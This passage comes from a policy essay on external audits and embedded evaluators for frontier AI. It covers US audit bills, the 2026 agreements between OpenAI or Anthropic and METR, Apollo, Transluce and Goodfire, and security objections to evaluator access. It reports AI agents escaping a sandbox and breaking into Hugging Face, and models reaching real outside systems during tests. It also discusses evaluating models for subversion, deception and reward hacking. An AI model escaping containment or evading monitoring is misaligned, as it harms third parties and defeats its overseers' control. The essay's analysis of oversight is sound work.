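An IVO could also subcontract part of an assessment to an organization with special expertise, such as the microbiologist's laboratory. The IVO would choose her, and the developer would have no formal veto. The government would know about her because the IVO must name its proposed subcontractors in the plan it submits for its license. Her access would still depend on the developer's choice of IVO, and she would answer the IVO's question under the IVO's confidentiality rules.

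Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. The ban expressly covers any requirement to give evaluators access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the statutes the clause targets. The bill describes the access that states may not require in more detail than the access that IVOs would get. A state could not adopt an equal-access rule for tests of biological risk, though one for tests of bias would probably fall outside the ban.

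Illinois law already provides for future federal audit rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, so that complying with them can satisfy the state requirement.

### For and against compulsory audits

Speaking in support of AB 1405 at a hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI, according to Citizen Portal. Jerry McNerney, who authored SB 813, told CIO Dive that AI models need more oversight as the public learns about their possible risks. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act mainly value its narrow coverage and single national standard. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce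 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the act covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and spares startups.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also argues on economic grounds that licensed verifiers would compete, attract engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government AI institutes, and build track records that others could use to judge them. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

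Competition would improve verification only if customers prefer strict verifiers. Hospitals, insurers and the public might, but under the FRONTIER Act the customer is the developer, which may not. The threat of losing a license gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but they risk losing it only after a model proves inadequately protected, which may take years or never become public. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers are, so Congress would at least have a chance to notice if they became too lenient.

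OpenAI backed the Illinois bill while an industry trade group opposed it, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, in *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, described the audits as contentious among some industry groups. Industry critics of the Great American AI Act objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements, the Washington Examiner reports.

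The best argument against acting now came from the California Chamber of Commerce, whose representative told the AB 1405 hearing that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The FRONTIER Act is open to the same criticism, since it directs auditors to follow "generally accepted" approaches that barely exist for frontier AI. The shortage of evaluators is another difficulty.

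Lawmakers can partly address a shortage of auditors through timing. Illinois gave the market until 2028 to develop. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for IVO assessments, and very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first one with spare capacity got its license. The compliance audits would start a year after enactment whether or not enough auditors existed. Waiting for the profession to mature has a drawback too, because firms have little reason to train auditors for audits that nobody requires.

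Other critics think the bills ask too little. When the Great American AI Act appeared, a safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Federal floor or ceiling

Technology companies complain mainly about the number of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the cost of audits. CCIA also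 asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it in 2026.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the debate over preemption has shifted in the states' favor. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so Illinois could keep its audits or make them stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan has not released the full text of the bill.

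Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. A Democratic Congress would then need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In February the White House opposed a Republican bill on AI transparency in Utah, calling it "unfixable". Crowell & Moring expects some openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain, according to its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

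According to Politico, Trahan's revision would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with few people involved. Companies do this work internally, often with unreleased models, so an auditor would need something close to an embedded assessment to check it.

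## Evaluators inside the companies, March to November 2026

No law required the embedded assessments of 2026. In the first, in March, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a pilot because it was short and covered only part of Anthropic's internal activity.

At about the same time, METR collected confidential information from a group of developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It needed the companies' approval to disclose unpublished information.

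Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator on site has advantages over one who works remotely. The developer can show her material that it would not send out of the building. She can ask the staff about an unexpected result and change her plan the same day. If the two sides have agreed on terms before an incident, she can also start investigating sooner.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behavior. Reuters reports that they originally planned to spend two days there. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and the work grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the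 last visit.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Mother Jones reports that the team had three people. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and team member Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. More researchers or a longer stay would have reduced this problem.

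OpenAI redacted unpublished information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI gave them in the end. But they disclosed that the worry that developers might be less willing to invite outsiders after the next serious incident had influenced their judgment when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

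This provides better evidence than the contracts do that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. It does not show that METR and Redwood withheld a finding, and they had a public-spirited reason for their caution. Still, readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if the law had required OpenAI to admit the evaluators. Evaluators working under a regulator's order would have had less reason to worry about not being invited back.

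OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to publish much less about a separate exercise that summer. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to study the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

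The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently tell readers about the redactions. When METR and Redwood announced the results on October 22, they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

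### The September promises

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on its own initiative. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said a few days later that these evaluators should have "editorial independence".

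"Employee-like access" could mean many things, since a company's employees do not all see the same systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, which had written the AEF-1 standard, offered a more precise definition on September 18. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of AI. It sets five conditions:

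1. **Independence.** The evaluator has full editorial control. AI developers do not own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** The developer embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer has limited time to request redactions and may do so only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
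4. **Protection from retaliation.** The developer does not punish unflattering conclusions with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would continue after a harsh report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. They can also talk to relevant staff one-on-one.

Like AEF-1, the letter does not ask developers to give all evaluators the same terms. It presents embedded assessments as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, which it also asks developers to provide.

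On September 22, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. The principles include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). According to Reuters, OpenAI also wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors to control their findings while companies protect sensitive information.

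Agreeing on the scope in advance gives both sides some certainty, but the evaluator has to negotiate before she knows what she will find. If she discovers halfway through that a problem began in a different training run, the company can say that run is outside the agreement. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give evaluators any further information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it.

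Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews. The evaluators therefore had to negotiate the details with each company.

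### The dispute over publication

Those negotiations became public in October. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that as of October 5 both were still asking for strict editorial control. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by October 8.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One of the people said the proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that restriction applied to whole organizations, METR could not study OpenAI and Anthropic in the same months. Because there are so few experienced evaluators, this would make it harder to compare developers.

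Both companies disputed the sources' description of their positions. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that it kept a right to approve only new firms' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

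The sources were describing talks that had changed within days, so these replies do not refute them. OpenAI's account of its standard practice also does not match the July and August exercise, in which METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions. But Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and neither company has published its negotiating drafts, so it is unclear how much control each originally demanded.

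In the same period, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organizations that investigated the Hugging Face incident. The report does not include OpenAI's reason for the dismissals.

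In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, treated the dismissals as a warning against self-regulation. His argument would be strong if OpenAI had dismissed the three for defending the evaluators' access, but the fears they expressed afterwards do not establish that it did. The dismissals could still make embedded assessments less useful, because an employee who suspects that colleagues lost their jobs for speaking up may tell an evaluator less, whatever the real reason was.

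### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said access would depend on what each evaluation needs, and listed versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord.

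**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the intentions of their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
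- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For this work, Apollo gets relevant code and data and records of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). It can also query versions of the model saved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad.

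Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

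The rule protects OpenAI from office rumors, but it gives the company a lot of control over information that exists only in employees' memories. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on tests, internal use and detection.

**METR** intends to carry out two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behavior, which goes against what the developer wants, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It can sample saved versions of the model, read transcripts from training and tests, and see monitoring records. The second assessment would cover monitoring, but as of November 16, METR and OpenAI had agreed on it only provisionally.

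In October METR, which has more experience inside AI companies than any other evaluator, had proposed broader terms for such work. It wrote that independent evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement that calls the agreed scope "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

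**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has described its terms most fully. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks starting in early December to judge how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. They will have access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its safety measures are sufficient.

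OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and office space, but Transluce does not accept payment for the work. Transluce may ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

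Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it has access to at least one. If Transluce found that this model deceived its users, it would have to leave the finding out of the public report. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers could not keep the finding from the committee. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to executives and then to the committee.

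**Goodfire** is sending interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings. They will analyze models during training runs to find and correct unwanted behavior. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Contract work for the developer could break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on commercial ties, so OpenAI's description of all four organizations as independent assessors may not fully fit Goodfire.

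The table compares the terms. A dash marks a term on which ITPro, Mother Jones and the NPR report give no details.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| **Evaluator's staff** | Six people | – | People whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
| **Models** | Selected released and unreleased models, and versions saved during training | Versions saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, including at least one for internal use only | Models during training runs, including their internals |
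| **Contact with employees** | Those whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | – |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other unpublished information; no published results on internal-only models | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
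| **Right to describe the limits** | Yes, including the effect of redactions and of OpenAI's refusals to confirm information | – | Yes, including refused requests for access | – |

Goodfire's terms may follow from the nature of its work, but the difference between Apollo's and Transluce's terms is harder to explain that way, because both organizations will judge whether OpenAI's tests would catch a deceptive model. Apollo has nearly three times as long as Transluce. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, while the Apollo terms that Mowshowitz quotes contain no such ban.

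There may be good reasons for the difference. Apollo is testing three other claims, and Transluce's agreement is a trial for a more complete assessment that the two sides plan for early 2027. An equal-access rule might allow the difference, but it would require OpenAI to justify it. Currently, nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Transluce asked for four months or whether Apollo objected to restrictions on employees.

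The published terms still improve on the confidential contracts of earlier years. Most of the detail comes from Apollo and Transluce. If developers had to publish the main terms of every agreement in the same format, readers could fill in the missing entries in the table.

### Anthropic, Faculty and other developers

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. When Reuters reported on the talks in October, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

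Anthropic's publication policy suggests that its evaluators may also get unequal terms. METR has worked with Anthropic before, so it should be able to decide what to publish. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it can withhold approval of Faculty's report. Anthropic says new firms need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship with the company. This might justify a period for comments and corrections, but it is a weaker reason to require approval. Requiring approval is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control.

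Accenture's role as an evaluator also raises a question about independence. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with AI developers. A small nonprofit can meet that condition more easily than a large consultancy whose clients buy AI systems and need help using them. But Accenture depends less on any single evaluation for its income than a small firm would, so losing access might matter less to it.

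Other developers have made less specific commitments. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support for embedded assessments in September, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Forum's letter links to a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as one of the calls for embedding evaluators. None of these statements sets a date, lists the systems evaluators could assess or gives them a right to publish.

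### Beyond any legal duty, short of the promise

Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome OpenAI's program because the evaluators are credible, the investigations are valuable and nobody was forcing the company to hold them. He is right that no law in force required these agreements. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, the EU's code of practice does not commit OpenAI to letting evaluators work inside the company, and the European Commission can order access only for its own staff and experts it appoints.

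The pilots also give evaluators more access than in 2025, when even the best-placed got only a few documents and a single interview. OpenAI offers training data, source code, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues still considered experimental in January. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

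Critics compare the program with what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said these conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

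OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

The disagreement is partly about what "employee-like" means. Employees at a large company do not see everything, and OpenAI has good reason to keep its product plans from an evaluator who studies deception. The Forum's definition allows for such limits by comparing an evaluator with senior employees who do similar risk assessments. The agreements do not meet even that narrower standard. A safety researcher on OpenAI's staff presumably does not need approval for each new colleague who talks to her about a training run, and she can read their messages about it. Transluce says that its access is "not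 comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI announced the program as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement omits Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. The accord does not specify how deep the access must be, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met it. The evaluators have no way to enforce Altman's pledge.

The agreements are also shorter than Charnock and colleagues recommend. Because developers constantly change their models and internal systems, Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A six-week study that ends in January cannot show whether OpenAI's tests still work on a model it trains in March. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, but it has not finalized the details with OpenAI.

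## Security and commercial objections, and the replies

OpenAI's agreements limit whom evaluators may talk to, what they may see and what they may publish. Developers defend such limits mainly as protection for their models and trade secrets, and some of the dangers are real. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) lists damage to a developer's trade secrets and safeguards among the main risks of outside access. It also lists harm to people whose data an evaluator sees, such as loan applicants whose records she uses to check whether a model treats them fairly. Researchers usually reduce that risk by collecting less data and disguising it before storing it.

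A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, examined the security risks in more detail. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on 39 experts, including people from developers and evaluators, and had support from Google. It rates each kind of access by how much it would help somebody steal, copy, tamper with or misuse a model. It rates changing a model's internals as the most dangerous, and sending queries and reading test results as the least, but finds no kind of access free of risk. The paper describes its ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

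The highest rating matters less for evaluators than it seems, because an evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy of the model that stays on the developer's servers and that no customer uses. Any damage to the safeguards would affect only that copy.

### Stolen models and leaked findings

A leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and anyone who steals its weights has the whole product. The thief can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. In February 2023 Meta sent its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

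Evaluators of closed models do not usually receive the weights, so a dishonest evaluator would usually have none to leak. The LLaMA leak is therefore a weak argument against testing, although it is a good argument against handing out weights.

An attacker could still reach a model through an evaluator's account. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) reports that unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through the environment of one of Anthropic's contractors, though Anthropic had no evidence that they got any further. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and a check of the evaluator's own security before it gets access. These measures make each evaluator safer, but every additional evaluator still adds accounts to protect.

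Evaluators also learn dangerous things. A microbiologist who tests a model version without refusal training may compile a list of questions that get useful answers about pathogens. She could also misuse that version herself, or somebody could steal her notes. Developers can vet her, limit how long she has access and agree with her in advance on what she will leave out of the published report. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require evaluators to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. The developer's own testers already have the same knowledge, but the danger grows with the number of people who share it.

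It is hard to say how often such incidents happen, because companies disclose few of them. Apart from LLaMA, none of Hurel and colleagues' examples involves people testing a model for its developer. In one, American prosecutors accused a former Google employee, who had access through his job, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing centers.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In a technique called distillation, the rival sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary API. Evaluators also need many answers, and those with the most access see the raw chain of thought too. Access to log-probabilities is a related problem because researchers have used them to work out hidden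 details of a model's architecture.

The DeepSeek allegation concerns a service that anyone could buy. A developer that sells answers to millions of strangers adds little risk by selling or giving them to a few dozen evaluators whose names it knows. Goyal and colleagues used 3,000 transcripts in their lie detection experiment, and a customer could collect that many in an afternoon. The objection is stronger for the raw chain of thought, since customers often cannot buy it and it may be more useful than final answers for training a copy.

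Developers can forbid evaluators to train on the answers, limit each account to what the test needs, and monitor for query patterns typical of distillation. But monitoring the queries also shows the developer the evaluator's test.

### Secrets carried to rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to fear that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Evaluators could do this without copying any files, because a developer cannot make them forget what they learn. An evaluator who hears over lunch that an expensive training method failed could save a rival months of work. Charnock and colleagues add that she may overhear conversations about matters outside her assignment, and that employees may informally tell her things they have not told their managers.

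Other professions handle the same difficulty with rules about people. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners may not accept paid work from a bank for a year after they stop examining it. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer's competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, evaluators might in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to move directly to a rival. This argument is plausible for job changes but not for organizations that study two developers at once. For those organizations, Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", people who see confidential information but are kept apart from competitive decisions. An evaluator could assign different staff to OpenAI and Anthropic and bar the two teams from sharing what they learn. This would restrict the evaluator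 much less than barring the whole organization from one of the developers.

Evaluators also have a commercial reason to prevent breaches. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, after hackers stole data from Mercor. An evaluator with five possible clients could hardly survive a similar breach.

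A person who knew of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if a new training method caused a model to deceive its users, the method would be both a trade secret and the explanation for the deception. Escorts and locked rooms don't settle whether the evaluator may publish the method, which is why the companies and evaluators argued over redactions in October 2026. A narrow right to redact, with a note to readers when a redaction affects the conclusions, protects most of the secret but makes the report somewhat less informative.

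### Staff time and launch dates

Engineers, lawyers and security staff have to set up accounts, vet evaluators, answer their questions and escort them around the building. If the evaluation must finish before a release, each extra week delays sales and may let a competitor launch first. Tests on live monitoring systems can set off false alarms that other employees have to investigate.

Charnock and colleagues point out that vetting and equipping an evaluator is much like hiring an employee. They suggest standard contracts, one staff member to coordinate the visit, and labels on evaluators' test traffic so that staff can filter out false alarms. Evaluators can also test versions of a model saved during training while the training continues. This need not delay the release, and it gives evaluators more time to repeat their tests.

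Finding problems late is also expensive. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "temporarily slowed model development" and caused great cost and delay to its research. Nobody can show that an earlier visit by evaluators would have found the weakness, but METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found holes in its monitoring that the company had not known about. A few weeks of staff time for one evaluation is hard to call prohibitive compared with the cost of a serious incident. A developer would have a much stronger objection if it had to provide that time for twenty evaluators before every release.

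### Lawsuits and bad publicity

An evaluator's notes could become evidence against a developer if they show that a monitoring system the developer had publicly vouched for missed an agent's unauthorized activity. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its computers. While access remains voluntary, developers that admit no evaluators avoid this legal risk, which may discourage the more responsible companies from granting access.

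Evaluators can agree to notify the developer if somebody demands their records, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. The developer can check a draft for factual errors and publish its own response. Charnock and colleagues also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would go too far, because companies could withdraw after seeing an unfavorable draft and readers would mostly get the reports that companies liked. Shopping for a lenient evaluator causes the same distortion.

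The remaining risk of embarrassment is not a good reason to refuse access, because an evaluation that could never embarrass the company would not tell the public anything. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept this risk. A better objection is that companies that admit evaluators are exposed to embarrassment while companies that refuse are not. But this counts against voluntary access, since a law that required every large developer to admit evaluators would expose them all to the same risk.

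### Evaluators who make mistakes or have interests of their own

In 2026 a mistake by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, caused real damage. Irregular ran an evaluation for OpenAI in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the fictional target's name happened to match a real website, and that the model broke into the site while treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems from outside firms' test environments. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an incident at Meta involved the same vendor. Irregular said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to one fault in one test scenario,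 which it has fixed.

This is the best evidence that evaluators can themselves be a danger. It also shows the risk of several developers relying on the same evaluator, since a single error reached three companies. Better records would have helped those companies find out which tests the error had affected. SC Media recommends that contracts cover the evaluator's underlying systems as well as the individual job, so that a customer can learn months later which version and configuration its test used. A licensing body could require such records from every evaluator and refuse to license those that cannot keep a test environment isolated.

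Evaluators also have an interest in expanding access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's, less than two months before Apollo announced its work inside OpenAI. An organization that sells evaluations or depends on them will tend to think the world needs more of them. Apollo's reasoning can still be checked. It says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident because the behavior arose much earlier in development, which is correct but limited. Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is a more serious conflict of interest, and developers who doubt evaluators' independence could remove much of that conflict by giving up the power to end access.

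### Supervised rooms and remote interfaces

An evaluator who works at the developer's offices can see very sensitive material without taking it away. Charnock and colleagues combine safeguards from several industries, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer vets the evaluator and agrees with her on the systems she will examine.
2. She works in a separate room on a computer that the company owns, with accounts that show her only what the assessment needs.
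3. An employee escorts her, and software records what she opens.
4. The company screens her notes before they leave the building.
5. Her accounts close when the work ends.

American patent lawyers use a similar arrangement to inspect the source code of a client's competitor. Under one court's rules, they read it on secured computers at the opposing lawyers' office, and every inspection is logged. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 under escort and on company devices, so OpenAI has tried the main parts of this procedure.

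Supervision also gives the developer power over the evaluator. Employees may speak less freely in front of an escort, and someone who screens notes for trade secrets can also spot criticism. The developer should not assign escorting or screening to the team whose work the evaluator is examining. A lawyer outside the company could hold disputed notes until the two sides agree on them.

Remote access through an interface suits narrower questions. It is cheaper than a visit, but the evaluator's account can be attacked over the internet, and the developer still runs the computer that receives the evaluator's questions.

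### Keeping the tests secret as well

A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions could train the model on them and spoil the test. Some questions are also dangerous, such as those on biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that researchers have concentrated on protecting developers and neglected the protection of evaluators.

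They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. P_E and R_M are the same with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Training data, for example, belong to both P_M and R_E, because the developer wants to hide them and the evaluator needs them to judge whether the model has memorized an answer. The evaluator's questions belong to P_E, and they can also belong to R_M, because the developer may want to read them to check that the evaluator is not stealing the model or using it to plan an attack.

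Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognized official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the pollution controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the system under test.

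Some companies promise certain customers not to keep their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues could not tell whether evaluators got the same promise or had any way to check it. They suggest three kinds of solution. A neutral organization could see both sides' information and pass on only what each is entitled to know. Cryptography could prove facts about a test without revealing the data, although in the work they reviewed it protected only the model. The most developed option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. It works in four steps:

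1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the program inside the enclave can read them.
4. The program releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

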